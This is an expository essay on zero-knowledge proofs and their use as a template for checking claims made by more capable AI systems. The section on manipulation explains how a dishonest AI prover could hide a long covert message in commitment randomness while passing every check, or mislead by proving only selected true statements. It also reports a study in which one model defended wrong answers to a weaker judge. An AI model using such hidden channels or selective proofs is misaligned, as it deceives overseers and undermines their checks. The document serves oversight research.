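# Zero-knowledge proofs as a template for checking claims by more knowledgeable AI systems

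## How a zero-knowledge proof works

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The prover makes the claim and may lie. The verifier, which has limited computing power, checks the claim and follows the agreed procedure. Cryptographers use these proofs when someone has to show that they handled secret data correctly. For instance, the auctioneer in a sealed-bid auction can prove which bid was the highest without disclosing any of the bids. Zero-knowledge proofs also interest people who work on AI, because anyone who questions an AI system may be in the verifier's position, dealing with a source that is more capable than they are and that they have no particular reason to trust. *Self-Proving LLMs* (Gozon and Tian, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture that Shafi Goldwasser and Orr Paradise gave at MIT, describes language models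 in similar terms.

The idea goes back to Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*. They contrasted proofs that can be written down in a book with proofs explained in class, where listeners can interrupt with questions. They then asked how much knowledge a proof must convey beyond the fact that the theorem is true. For one problem in number theory that nobody knew how to solve quickly, they showed that a proof need not convey any. It was unclear at the time whether this was more than a curiosity, and the paper took three years to be accepted, as Barak, Kalai and colleagues (2023) recall in *On the works of Avi Wigderson*.

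### Statements, witnesses and relations

Barak and colleagues give the example of the claim that N = 1,013,883,390,263,903 has a factor ending in the digit 7. Anyone who knows that N = 32,722,259 × 30,984,517 can prove this by showing the two factors. The claim is the statement, x, and the pair of factors is the witness, w, which is the evidence that makes the claim checkable. The verifier multiplies the two factors to confirm that they give N, then checks that the second ends in 7. This procedure is the verification predicate. The relation R is the set of all pairs (x, w) that pass the check, and R(x, w) means that the pair belongs to R.

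Problems with this structure form the class NP. A statement x is true exactly when some short witness w satisfies R(x, w), and a computer can check the pair quickly. "Short" and "quickly" mean that the length of w and the checking time are bounded by a polynomial in the length of x. Finding w can be much harder than checking it. Existing algorithms can easily factor the N above, but on ordinary computers they become impractical for numbers of more than a few hundred digits, while multiplying two numbers of that size remains easy.

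The obvious way to prove an NP statement is therefore to show the verifier the witness w. The verifier runs the check, and no prover can fool it, because a false statement has no witness. But as Vadhan (2007) points out in *The Complexity of Zero Knowledge*, a verifier who has seen the witness can copy it and convince other people of the same statement. If the witness is a private key, showing it once gives the key away.

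Zero-knowledge proofs avoid this by extending the ordinary notion of proof so that the verifier can make random choices and the two parties can exchange messages. Both additions are necessary. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson note in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (full version 1991) that if the prover sends only a single message and the parties share nothing beforehand, zero knowledge is possible only for claims that the verifier could have settled alone with a fast randomized algorithm. The same holds if the verifier must never accept a false statement, so zero-knowledge proofs of harder claims have to allow some small probability of error.

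### The three-colouring protocol

The standard example is also due to Goldreich and colleagues. The statement x is a graph, which is a set of n points (vertices) and m lines (edges), each joining two points. The claim is that every vertex can be given one of three colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. The witness w is such a colouring. Checking a colouring takes one pass through the edges, but nobody knows a fast general method for finding a valid one.

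They first describe the protocol with physical boxes, each with its own lock and key. The prover holds a valid colouring, and a round goes like this:

1. The prover picks at random one of the six ways of permuting the three colours (red becomes blue, blue becomes green, and so on) and recolours the whole graph accordingly.
2. It puts the new colour of each vertex into a box marked with the number of that vertex, locks all n boxes and sends them to the verifier without the keys.
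3. The verifier picks one of the m edges at random and names it.
4. The prover sends the keys to the two boxes at the ends of that edge.
5. The verifier opens the two boxes. If they contain two different colours, the round is passed; if not, the verifier rejects the claim and stops.

The parties then repeat the process with new boxes and a fresh permutation of the colours. Because the permutation changes, "red" in one round has no connection to "red" in the next, and the verifier sees only a random pair of different colours each time. If the permutation stayed the same, the verifier could eventually work out the whole colouring, edge by edge.

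Suppose the graph has no valid colouring. However the prover fills the boxes, at least one edge will have the same colour at both ends (or a box will contain something that is not a colour), and the verifier picks that edge with probability at least 1/m. A cheating prover therefore passes one round with probability at most 1 − 1/m, and k rounds with probability at most (1 − 1/m)^k. For a graph with 100 edges, this bound is 0.99 after one round, about 0.37 after 100 rounds, and about 0.00004 after 1,000. Goldreich and colleagues prescribe m² rounds, here 10,000, which pushes the probability below e^−m, or about 4 × 10^−44.

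This calculation holds however clever the prover is, but it depends on the order of events. A prover that knew in advance which edge the verifier would name could put two different colours in those two boxes, put anything in the others, and pass every time. So the prover must lock the boxes before the verifier chooses, the contents must then stay fixed, and the choice must be unpredictable. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989) stress in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, the journal version of their paper, that under these conditions the verifier doesn't need to know the prover's program or trust anything except its own coin tosses.

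On a computer, a commitment scheme replaces the boxes. To commit to a colour, the prover encrypts it together with a random string r and sends the result. To open the commitment, the prover sends the colour and r, and the verifier repeats the encryption and checks that the result matches. The scheme must be hiding, meaning that the verifier cannot tell what the encrypted message contains, and binding, meaning that the prover cannot later open it as something else. In the protocol of Goldreich and colleagues, each encrypted message has only one possible decryption, so the scheme is binding even against a prover with unlimited computing power, but it is hiding only against a verifier without the power to break the encryption. Other schemes can reverse these strengths, but Vadhan notes that no scheme can be both hiding and binding when both parties have unlimited computing power. This is because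 if a commitment contains no information about the colour, there must be a way to open it as a different colour, and a prover with unlimited time will find it.

### Completeness, soundness and zero knowledge

The protocol has three properties that together define a zero-knowledge proof. P is the honest prover, V is the honest verifier, and P* and V* are a prover and verifier that may deviate from the protocol in any way.

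- Completeness: for every pair (x, w) in R, if P has x and w and V has x, then V accepts with probability at least 1 − c, where c is a small number.
- Soundness: for every false x and every prover P*, V accepts with probability at most s, where s is a small number.
- Zero knowledge: for every efficient verifier V* there is an efficient algorithm, the simulator, which takes only x as its input and which, for every true x, produces an output that no efficient test can tell apart from what V* sees when it deals with P.

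The values of c and s are set by convention. Barak and colleagues use c = 0 and s = 1/2, and Vadhan uses 1/3 for both. Repeating the protocol can make the errors as small as desired. A single round of the three-colouring protocol has c = 0 and s = 1 − 1/m.

Soundness protects the verifier against every possible prover, while zero knowledge protects the prover against every efficient verifier, including dishonest ones. Neither property lets the verifier infer anything from a failed proof. If the prover cannot or will not convince the verifier, x may still be true, and the verifier would need a separate proof to establish that x is false.

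The phrase "no efficient test can tell apart" also has an exact meaning. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a judge who receives either a real record of the conversation or a simulated one, and announces a verdict of 0 or 1. The two kinds of record are indistinguishable if the verdict of every polynomial-time judge is essentially unrelated to which kind it received.

Zero knowledge must hold for every verifier, including dishonest ones, and a protocol about graphs shows why. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the vertices of the first can turn it into the second. To check a prover's claim that two graphs are not isomorphic, the verifier secretly picks one of them by tossing a coin, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which one it was. If the graphs are not isomorphic, a prover with enough computing power always answers correctly. If they are isomorphic, the shuffled copy could equally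 have come from either graph, so the prover is right only half the time. An honest verifier learns nothing from the answer because it already knows which graph it picked. But a dishonest verifier could send a third graph and learn something about it that it could not have computed. Vadhan describes this protocol as zero-knowledge only for honest verifiers. Goldreich and colleagues fixed this by making the verifier first show that it knows how it produced the graph it is asking about.

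### The simulator

Showing that the three-colouring protocol is zero-knowledge requires building the simulator. It has the graph but no colouring, and it can run, stop and restart the program of V*. In each round, the simulator of Goldreich and colleagues guesses at random which edge V* will name. It puts two different random colours in the boxes for the ends of that edge and a meaningless value in every other box, then locks the boxes and passes them to V*. If V* names the guessed edge, the simulator opens the two boxes and adds the round to its record. Otherwise, it discards the attempt, returns V* to its state before the round and tries again.

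The guess is right about once in m tries. For the graph with 100 edges, each recorded round therefore takes about 100 attempts, and a transcript of 1,000 rounds takes about 100,000. A computer can easily do this, and the work grows only polynomially with the size of the graph.

In both real and simulated rounds, V* receives n locked boxes, names an edge and finds two different colours, with all six ordered pairs equally likely. The rounds differ only in the unopened boxes, which hold proper colours in a real round and junk in a simulated one. V* could notice this difference only by seeing inside a closed commitment. A dishonest V* might study the boxes before choosing its edge, but if its choice depended noticeably on their contents, one could use V* to break the encryption, which is secure by assumption.

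The verifier learns nothing from the prover because it could have computed anything useful by running the simulator instead. Suppose that V*, after dealing with the prover, could compute something about the graph, such as whether two distant vertices have the same colour in the prover's colouring. It could have applied the same computation to a simulated transcript. The result would have been just as good, since otherwise the computation would distinguish real transcripts from simulated ones. Goldwasser and colleagues illustrated this in 1985 with a reporter who is thinking of telephoning a police officer about a crime. If the reporter could produce the same conversations, with the same probabilities, at home at a typewriter, there is no point in making the call.

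Because anyone can forge a transcript without having a colouring, the transcript alone should not convince anybody. The verifier is convinced because it chose the edges itself, at random, after the boxes had arrived. The simulator forges a transcript by discarding about 99 of every 100 attempts, which a prover facing a live verifier cannot do. This also means that the verifier cannot convince a third person by showing them the transcript, since they cannot tell whether there was ever a prover.

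The simulator's method also explains why the rounds come one after another. Sending all 1,000 sets of boxes at once and having the verifier name 1,000 edges in reply would be faster, but the simulator would then have to guess all 1,000 edges in a single attempt, with a one in 100^1000 chance of success. Repeating a proof in sequence preserves zero knowledge in its usual cryptographic form, but repeating it in parallel does not in general, as Goldreich explains in the tutorial *Zero-Knowledge*. Three-colouring proofs can avoid this problem, for example by having the verifier commit to all of its edges before the prover sends any boxes.

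### The general theorem and its limits

Three-colouring matters because it is NP-complete, which means that any NP statement can be translated into a graph that has a valid three-colouring exactly when the statement is true. Witnesses can be translated too. Barak and colleagues describe the translation as three fast algorithms. The first turns the statement x into a graph, the second turns a witness for x into a colouring of that graph, and the third turns any valid colouring back into a witness. To prove that N has a factor ending in 7, the two parties each compute the graph for this claim, the prover converts its two factors into a colouring, and they run the protocol as before. The auction works the same way, where x is the encrypted bids and the announced result, and the witness w is the information needed to decrypt and compare the bids.

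This gives the general theorem that if one-way functions exist, every NP statement has a zero-knowledge proof. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert, even on random outputs, and is what one needs to build commitments. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, although nearly all of modern cryptography assumes they do.

The assumption that one-way functions exist is apparently necessary, at least if NP contains hard problems. Ostrovsky and Wigderson showed in the early 1990s that if NP problems are hard on average, zero-knowledge proofs for NP imply one-way functions, and Hirahara and Nanashima showed in 2024 that worst-case hardness is enough. Those results concern protocols with tiny errors. In *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026), Chakraborty, Hulett and colleagues extended them to protocols with large errors, provided that the number of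 messages is fixed and the verifier keeps none of its coin tosses secret. They also require that the completeness error, the soundness error and the zero-knowledge error (roughly, how far the simulation may differ from a real exchange) add up to noticeably less than 1. This threshold is natural because a protocol can reach a sum of exactly 1 without cryptography. For example, suppose a shared random string makes the verifier reject outright with probability 0.2, accept outright with probability 0.3, and otherwise check the witness, which the prover sends in the open. The three errors are then 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. *Weak Zero-Knowledge and One-Way Functions* (2026) contains a related theorem, with a stricter condition on the errors that also depends on the number of messages.

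The theorem covers "every NP statement", which means only statements for which somebody has written down the relation R in enough detail for a computer to check it. Blum (1986), in *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It*, applied the method to mathematics, so that a mathematician can show that they have a proof of a theorem without revealing anything about the proof. The hidden proof has to be a standard one in a given logical system, because the axioms and rules of that system supply the relation. The protocol establishes only that some w satisfies R(x, w), even if R fails to match what the verifier had in mind.

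Vadhan observes that an honest prover must have some advantage over the verifier, because otherwise the verifier could run the prover's program itself. In cryptography the advantage is normally possession of the witness w. For example, someone picks two large primes, publishes their product and keeps the primes secret. The honest prover in the theorem of Goldreich and colleagues runs in polynomial time if it has w, but otherwise it would first have to find a witness, which may take exponentially long. A party that believes x is true, even for good reasons, but has no witness has nothing to put in the boxes.

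The alternative is to give the prover vastly more computing power, as in the protocol for non-isomorphic graphs, where no one knows of a short witness. Interactive proofs of this kind cover every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, a class known as PSPACE, which computer scientists believe is far larger than NP. Under the same assumption as before, all of these proofs have zero-knowledge versions. However, an honest prover can exist without there being a practical way to build it, a difficulty that Gozon and Tian raise for language models.

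### Arguments, proofs of knowledge and other variants

Strictly speaking, a proof is sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power, while an argument is sound only against provers with bounded computing power, so fooling the verifier is infeasible but not impossible. The commitments can determine which of the two a protocol provides. The three-colouring protocol above is a proof because its commitments are unconditionally binding. If their binding relied on some computation being hard, it would be an argument.

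Soundness guarantees that a witness exists, but sometimes the verifier wants to check whether the prover knows one. For example, the verifier can use a fast test to confirm that a number is composite, and therefore has factors, but may still want to find out whether the prover knows them. A proof of knowledge is a protocol in which a suitable algorithm, called an extractor, could obtain a valid witness from any prover that convinces the verifier.

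Witness hiding is a weaker form of secrecy than zero knowledge. Feige and Shamir's *Witness Indistinguishable and Witness Hiding Protocols* defines it as requiring that, after the proof, the verifier cannot compute any witness it did not know beforehand. The verifier may learn something, such as a few digits of a secret factor, as long as this does not let it work out the whole factor.

A non-interactive proof is a single message from the prover, which the verifier checks without asking anything. To be zero-knowledge, such a proof needs extra help, usually a random string that both parties can see beforehand and that neither chose. This help is how such proofs avoid the restriction on single messages.

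Succinct verification means checking a computation with far less work than running it. It is separate from secrecy, and the three-colouring protocol does not provide it, because the 10,000 rounds prescribed for a graph with 100 edges take far more work than looking at the colouring once. Other constructions do reduce the work of checking. Vadhan describes probabilistically checkable proofs, which are written in a format that lets the verifier catch a false statement with good probability by reading a constant number of randomly chosen bits, however long the proof is.

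## What the comparison with AI oversight claims, and whether hiding the evidence helps

In this comparison, an AI system is the prover and its overseer is the verifier. The overseer may be a user with a question, a company that deploys the system or a regulator. It has less computing power or less knowledge than the system and must decide whether to accept a claim. The witness w is what the system knows and the overseer doesn't.

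### Who makes the comparison

Most researchers who compare AI oversight to zero-knowledge proofs adopt the prover and the verifier but leave out the secrecy. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, cast an AI model as the prover and a person as the verifier. In one of their examples, a language model drafts a long legal contract. Whether each passage is right depends on human judgment, and paying someone to read every passage would cost too much. They therefore look for protocols that let the verifier check the whole contract with only a few human judgments. The two parties differ in how much work they can do, but neither has information that the other isn't allowed to see.

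In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) make the verifier a weaker AI system that people trust. A powerful system writes code, and the verifier, which could not have written it, checks whether the code meets a specification in ordinary language. They also define a zero-knowledge version, mainly to stop outsiders from copying a model by questioning it.

The lecture notes by Gozon and Tian describe a verification program that stands between a language model and its user and must accept an answer before the user relies on it. This is appealing because soundness applies to every answer, whereas a model that scores 90% on a benchmark may still be wrong about the user's question. In another lecture from the same course, published by MIT (2026), the prover is whoever trained the model, and the client can query the model but cannot see its weights, the numbers that determine its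 behaviour.

The boldest claim comes from Zhang and Sedoc (2025), who argue in *Human-LLM Deliberation as an Interactive Zero-knowledge Proof Protocol* that a structured dialogue between a person and a language model is an interactive proof and can be extended to a zero-knowledge one. Their later paper with Dean Foster, *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026), is more cautious. They treat the model's weights and any documents it has retrieved as its private state, and prove that if a full dialogue is zero-knowledge for an honest verifier, it remains so when the verifier stops early. But they do not build a simulator for conversations with a language model, so they do not show that any such conversation is zero-knowledge.

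In the worked examples, the zero-knowledge property holds only because there is no secret to protect. One example is a model's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser picks one of the J requirements at random, such as that a certain speaker's two sessions don't overlap, and checks it against the records. If the schedule has a conflict, the check finds it with probability at least 1/J. The organiser could have worked out every answer from the same records, so a simulator can too.

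### Four ways of knowing more

An AI system can know more than its overseer in at least four ways, and a witness does not capture all of them.

The AI system may hold a particular secret, such as a private key, a medical file or an unpublished design. The comparison fits this case exactly, because the secret is a definite string w and R defines what makes it good evidence for x. Even an overseer as intelligent as the system could not proceed without w.

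An AI system may have more computing power than whoever is checking its claims. If a long search produces a short result that can be checked, such as the factors of a number or a formal proof of a theorem, that result is a witness, even though the system started with no secret. But some searches produce no such result, as with the protocol for non-isomorphic graphs.

The system may also have a skill it cannot explain, such as telling from a photograph whether a weld is sound. One could treat the model's weights as the witness. Fortune (2023) reports that after Twitter released the code for its ranking algorithm but not the weights, the computer scientist Daniel Kang did something similar by producing a zero-knowledge proof that the algorithm had run as stated. Such a proof establishes which computation produced an output, but not whether the output is correct. It could show that certain weights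 give the answer "sound" without showing that the weld will hold. To check the answer itself, the overseer needs a relation that defines the correct answer, and Gozon and Tian note that the people training a model may know the correct answers only for a finite set of labelled examples.

Finally, the system may have observed more of the world than its overseers. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine a model trained to predict what cameras and other sensors will show. Some plans would tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is happening. The model may in some sense know about the tampering, while its overseers see only the pictures. Using a recording as the witness would not rule out tampering, because a relation that accepts any reassuring footage will also accept footage from a tampered camera. The useful knowledge is inside the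 model, in a form that nobody knows how to check. Zhang and colleagues state that their protocol does not extract this kind of knowledge.

Real cases often involve both a secret and a skill. A system that assesses a patient's scan has the scan, which is a secret, and the ability to interpret it, which is a skill. A zero-knowledge proof can keep the scan private while showing that a given program produced the diagnosis, but the accuracy of the diagnosis depends on the system's skill.

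### The argument in five premises

The case for using zero-knowledge proofs as a template for oversight needs five premises:

1. Someone can write the claim in the form "there is a w with R(x, w)".
2. The overseer has the right R and can have it checked.
3. A cheating AI system cannot break the assumptions behind soundness.
4. An honest AI system can find w and run the protocol at an acceptable cost.
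5. The overseer gains from not seeing w.

Suppose an AI system writes a program and claims that the program will never delete a customer's records. The statement x is the program together with a formal version of this rule, w is a formal proof that the program obeys the rule, and R(x, w) holds if a proof checker accepts w. If the rule covers the main database but omits the backups, the overseer has the wrong R. A system that can open a commitment in two ways can get an unsafe program accepted. If the program is safe but the system cannot find a proof, the overseer will reject a true claim.

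In this example, it is hard to see what the overseer would gain from not seeing the proof. The first four premises are enough for it to accept true claims and reject false ones, and dropping the fifth leaves an ordinary interactive proof. When a short witness w exists, the system can simply send it, without any interaction. If w is hidden instead, the overseer has to accept a small chance of error, the system has more work to do, and many protocols add an assumption that some computation is too hard for the prover. Secrecy is justified only if its benefit outweighs these drawbacks.

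### When hiding the evidence helps

Hiding the evidence is often useful when it belongs to somebody else. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) adds confidential evidence, w, to the kind of problem that Chen and colleagues study. Its examples include an employee's medical records and the secret structure of a drug molecule. An employer needs to know whether someone is fit to work at heights, but has no right to see their medical file.

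The secrecy directly protects the employee. It also helps the overseer indirectly, because the employee might otherwise refuse the check. The overseer also doesn't have to store the file safely, which organisations often fail to do. Chiesa and colleagues mention that the AI company DeepSeek left a database with more than a million log entries, including chat histories, open to anyone on the internet.

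Hiding the evidence helps the overseer more directly when the knowledge is dangerous. If an AI system finds a way to break into widely used software, a security agency may need to know that the attack is real without receiving a working copy that it could lose or leak. Google's proof about its hidden quantum circuits, covered in a later section, withheld technical details in this way. However, the AI system and its operator still have w, so the proof doesn't help an overseer who is worried about what they will do with it.

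Secrecy also matters when outsiders inspect an AI developer. Kang told Fortune that Twitter had good reasons to keep its weights private, since they were commercially valuable and contained private data. Kang also said that companies can and do lie to auditors. A zero-knowledge proof lets the auditor check a computation without trusting the company or seeing the weights. Chiesa and colleagues list systems that use these proofs to audit private training data and to test whether a model's decisions are fair. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) applies them to the explanations that regulations often require, which a company may also have an incentive to manipulate.

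The same need arises between governments that distrust each other. Gozon and Tian list nuclear disarmament among the applications, and the essay *When verification brings no significant risks, refusal is a confession* recommends zero-knowledge proofs for agreements on AI where the amount of confidential data is small. In these inspections, the party that may lie is a company or a state. Its advantage is that it holds a secret, and its inspectors may be just as capable. The comparison works well for these inspections, but we can learn little from it about overseeing a system that is more capable than its overseer.

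An organisation can keep evidence confidential without using zero-knowledge proofs. In *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026) propose that an AI system return a machine-checkable proof with each answer, for example that a tax calculation follows the published rules. The organisation using the answer has the proof checked and records a commitment to it on a ledger that nobody can later alter. It then acts on the answer and keeps the proof private, revealing it in full to an auditor only if there is an audit.

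### Why overseers usually want the evidence

When no one else has a claim to secrecy, an overseer generally has good reasons to look at the evidence, one of which is that people find mistakes by reading. The relation R contains only the conditions that the people who wrote it thought of. Someone who reads the program in the earlier example might notice that it leaves the backups unprotected, or that the only reason it never deletes a record is that it crashes on startup. If the program is part of the secret, the overseer cannot notice either problem and has to rely on R being right. Zhang and colleagues make the related point that checking a formal object does not show that it faithfully represents the original claim.

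Some experimental evidence suggests that people judge worse when they cannot see the relevant material. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Michael and colleagues in which a single consultant argued for an answer and a less informed judge asked questions. Many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. This is a reason not to hide evidence in an informal exchange just because zero-knowledge proofs do so safely. It doesn't count against a protocol with proven soundness, where the verifier doesn't rely on its impression of the arguments.

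Overseers also want to use what they have checked. A company that asks for a program, design or plan needs the thing itself, and a proof that the AI system has a good one is of little use. And an overseer may need to justify its decision to a court or the public. The transcript of an interactive zero-knowledge proof cannot convince them, because anyone could have forged it. A non-interactive proof can be passed on, but it reveals nothing beyond the fact that the claim is true.

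Much of the research on overseeing advanced AI also aims at disclosure. Christiano and colleagues want to find out what a model knows that its overseers do not, whereas a zero-knowledge protocol guarantees that the verifier learns nothing beyond whether the claim is true. An overseer worried that the system is concealing something, such as a tampered camera, should not want a method that lets it conceal more.

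The evidence may be too long for anyone to read. Max Tegmark makes this point in the talk *Provably Safe AI*, which describes AI systems that write both a program and a proof that it meets its specification. A person can trust the result without reading either, because a program of about 300 lines of Python can check the proof. But this shows only that the overseer doesn't need to read w. Having w on file would still help, because the overseer could search it, test parts of it and return to it if something goes wrong.

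### Whether zero knowledge protects against manipulation

Overseers may also have a reason to avoid the evidence even when it is short and nobody else wants it kept secret, because reading anything written by a capable enough AI system might be dangerous. The 2010 forum post *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* points out that a valid mathematical proof could also contain a message that tricks its reader into giving the system more influence. A comment below the post describes the danger as correct information with "all of its degrees of freedom besides correctness optimized against you". A zero-knowledge proof seems to be the remedy, since the verifier sees nothing it could not have produced alone.

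This is true when the prover is honest. In the three-colouring protocol, the honest prover's messages are indistinguishable from the simulator's, so they cannot carry content tailored to the reader. But the overseer is worried about a dishonest prover, and the definition of zero knowledge covers only the honest prover P. Hammond and Adam-Day note that soundness and completeness can be seen as properties of the verifier, while zero knowledge is a property of the prover. An overseer can secure soundness by following its own part of the protocol, but it cannot make the AI system follow the prover's part, which zero knowledge depends on.

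A dishonest prover can use the three-colouring protocol to send the verifier a long message. Whenever the prover opens a box, it reveals the string r that it used for the encryption, and the verifier cannot check that the prover chose r at random. If r is 128 bits long, it can hold 16 characters of text. A prover with a valid colouring could put the next 12 characters of its message into the strings for all the boxes in a round, and use the remaining bits to make the strings differ. The verifier then receives those 12 characters whichever edge it names. Over the 10,000 rounds prescribed for a graph with 100 edges, the prover can send 120,000 characters, or roughly 20,000 words. The statement being proved is still true, every check passes, and the protocol remains sound. The altered strings may weaken the secrecy of the colouring, but a prover trying to manipulate its overseer has no reason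 to protect that secrecy.

The obvious defence is to have a program read the messages and report to the overseer only whether it accepts. The 2010 post proposes such a filter and has it report after a fixed time, so that the system cannot use the delay to send a signal. If the filter works, the overseer receives a single bit. But this protection comes from the filter rather than from zero knowledge, since the overseer would receive the same bit if the system sent w to the program openly.

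If a person carries out the checks, there is no such barrier. The soundness theorem of Zhang and colleagues allows for human error, but it requires a guaranteed rate of correct checking against every prover, including one that gives accurate answers in a form that is harder to check. Nobody has measured such a rate. In simulations without prescribed checks, Zhang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 defend wrong answers to 198 difficult science questions before a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The weaker model accepted 12 wrong answers, and 18 when the prover was also told that its judge was a smaller model and instructed to keep up a convincing defence. That difference could be due to chance. The rates are low, but they come from two simple instructions to one model, and a more capable prover that searched for weaknesses could get more wrong answers accepted.

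Even if the overseer accepts only true statements, the AI system can choose which true statements to prove. If it favours one supplier over another, it can prove that the favoured supplier delivered on time in 2024 and 2025, and offer nothing about 2026. Each proof is sound and may be perfectly zero-knowledge, but together they give a misleading impression. The overseer can reduce this problem by choosing the questions itself. But if it asks about 2026 and gets no proof, it cannot tell whether the deliveries were late or the system was unable or unwilling to prove they were on time.

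The 2010 post tried to remove this freedom too, so that the overseer could obtain a full answer, such as a proof of a theorem, without letting the system choose among the valid ones. The overseer would first ask whether a proof of length 1 exists, then length 2, and so on. It would then recover the shortest proof one bit at a time, by asking whether some proof of that length begins with 0, then with 00 or 01. At each step the system would have to give a proof to the filter, which would report only whether it was valid. If the system always found a proof when one existed, the overseer would end up with the first of the shortest proofs in alphabetical order, and the system could not influence which proof that was. To discourage silence, the overseer would destroy any system that failed to produce a proof. In later edits, the author conceded that nobody knew how to prove that an AI system would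 respond to this threat as intended, and then that the scheme did not work at all.

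## What it means for a prover to know a witness

For some statements, a guarantee that a witness exists is useless. Take the powers of 2 modulo 23, which are the remainders left after dividing 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and so on by 23. They repeat a cycle of eleven values (2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12 and 1). Suppose a prover claims that 13 is one of them. The witness is an exponent w for which 2^w = 13 modulo 23, and a quick test confirms that w exists without finding it. With much larger numbers the test stays quick, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to find the exponent. This makes w suitable as a private key, with 13 as the matching public key. A login system that uses these keys has to check that the person logging in knows w, because it is already certain that w exists.

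The same problem arises in proofs about AI systems. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a way for a company to prove that it ran a particular language model on a customer's request. The company publishes hashes, which are short, fixed-length fingerprints of the model and the data. Nearly every possible hash is the fingerprint of something, so the company has to show that it holds the matching data, because showing only that such data exists would establish almost nothing.

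### The extractor

Goldwasser and colleagues suggested the idea of a proof of knowledge in 1985 but did not define it formally. Feige, Fiat and Shamir published one definition and Tompa and Woll another. *On Defining Proofs of Knowledge* (Bellare and Goldreich, 1992) gave the version that became standard. Informally, a prover knows w if someone could modify it to output w. More exactly, the extractor K must be able to compute w efficiently by using the prover as a component. K can send any sequence of messages that a verifier might send, read the replies, and return to an earlier point in the conversation to continue with a different message, but it cannot look inside the prover.

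Let p(x) be the probability that a prover P convinces the verifier V of the statement x. The definition also has an error term κ(x), the knowledge error, which is roughly the chance that a prover without a witness gets through anyway. V is a knowledge verifier for the relation R with error κ if it meets two conditions:

- Non-triviality: some prover convinces V of every true x with probability 1.
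- Validity: there are a constant c and an extractor K such that, for every prover P and every true x with p(x) > κ(x), K outputs some w with R(x, w) in an expected number of steps of at most |x|^c / (p(x) − κ(x)), where |x| is the length of x.

The fraction means that the more often the prover succeeds, the fewer steps the extractor may take. If κ is 1/2, the extractor finds the witness within 2|x|^c steps on average when the prover always convinces V, and within 100|x|^c when the prover succeeds 51% of the time. The definition guarantees nothing about a prover that succeeds half the time, which may not know a witness.

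Earlier definitions required extraction only from provers that succeed reasonably often. Bellare and Goldreich use an encryption scheme to show why this is too weak. In the scheme, a device decrypts a message only for someone who first proves that they already know its contents. The designers want to conclude that the device never reveals anything new to that person. But even a prover that rarely succeeds gets a decrypted message each time it does, so the argument has to cover rare successes too.

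Validity places no limit on the prover's computing power, and each call to the prover counts as one step for the extractor, so it makes sense to discuss what a machine knows even when it can do far more than its verifier. Validity doesn't cover false statements, so a protocol that has to reject them needs soundness as a separate property. The login computer doesn't need soundness, because it registered the public key itself and knows that a matching private key exists. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026) still uses the definition, restricted to efficient provers, for proofs that a logical formula has no solution.

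### Schnorr's protocol in small numbers

The cryptographer Claus Schnorr published a simple proof of knowledge for exponents in 1989. Everyone knows the modulus 23, the base g = 2 and the public key h = 13. The prover's secret is w = 7, since 2^7 = 128, which leaves 13 on division by 23. Because 2^11 leaves 1, exponents repeat every 11 steps and one can calculate with them modulo 11. A round goes like this:

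1. The prover picks a random number r from 0 to 10 and sends the commitment t = g^r. With r = 5, the commitment is 9.
2. The verifier sends a random challenge c from 0 to 10, in this case 3.
3. The prover answers with s = r + cw modulo 11. Here 5 + 3 × 7 = 26, which leaves 4.
4. The verifier checks that g^s = t × h^c modulo 23. The left side is 2^4 = 16. On the right, 13^3 leaves 12, and 9 × 12 = 108 leaves 16 as well, so the verifier accepts.

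The verifier now knows that 4 = r + 3w modulo 11, but this equation has two unknowns, and finding r from 9 is the same kind of problem as finding w from 13.

The extractor gets a second equation. It returns the prover to the moment after it sent 9 and issues the challenge 8 instead. The prover still has r = 5, so it computes 5 + 8 × 7 = 61 and answers 6. Subtracting 6 = r + 8w from 4 = r + 3w removes r and gives

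w = (4 − 6) / (3 − 8) = 2/5 modulo 11.

Dividing 2 by 5 modulo 11 means finding the number that gives 2 modulo 11 when multiplied by 5. That number is 7, because 5 × 7 = 35, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 11. The extractor has therefore recovered the secret, 7.

This also works on an unreliable prover. Suppose the prover answers only six of the eleven challenges correctly for every commitment. The extractor can recognise correct answers by running the verifier's check. On average, it needs about two attempts to get a first correct answer and about two more to get another from the same commitment.

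A prover that doesn't know w can prepare for only one challenge. If it guesses that the challenge will be 3 and chooses 4 as its answer, it can work backwards to a commitment that passes the check, which is 9. It then passes with probability 1/11. If it could answer two challenges from the same commitment, it could do the subtraction itself and find w. The knowledge error of one round is therefore 1/11, and ten rounds in sequence reduce it to about 1 in 26 billion. Real systems use groups with around 2^256 elements, so one round is enough.

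An honest verifier could use the same backwards calculation to forge the record 9, 3, 4 without knowing the secret w, so the record reveals nothing about it. As Bellare and Goldreich point out, the extractor can therefore never recover the secret from one accepting conversation if the protocol is zero-knowledge. The extractor succeeds because it can rewind the prover, which a verifier in an ordinary conversation cannot do.

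### Rewinding a model

Rewinding a human prover is only a thought experiment, because nobody can return a person to an earlier state of mind and ask them something else. But whoever runs an AI model can save its state and restore it later. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) use this ability to build a new kind of proof, which a later section covers. They note that the approach extends to any program running in a virtual machine whose state the verifier can save.

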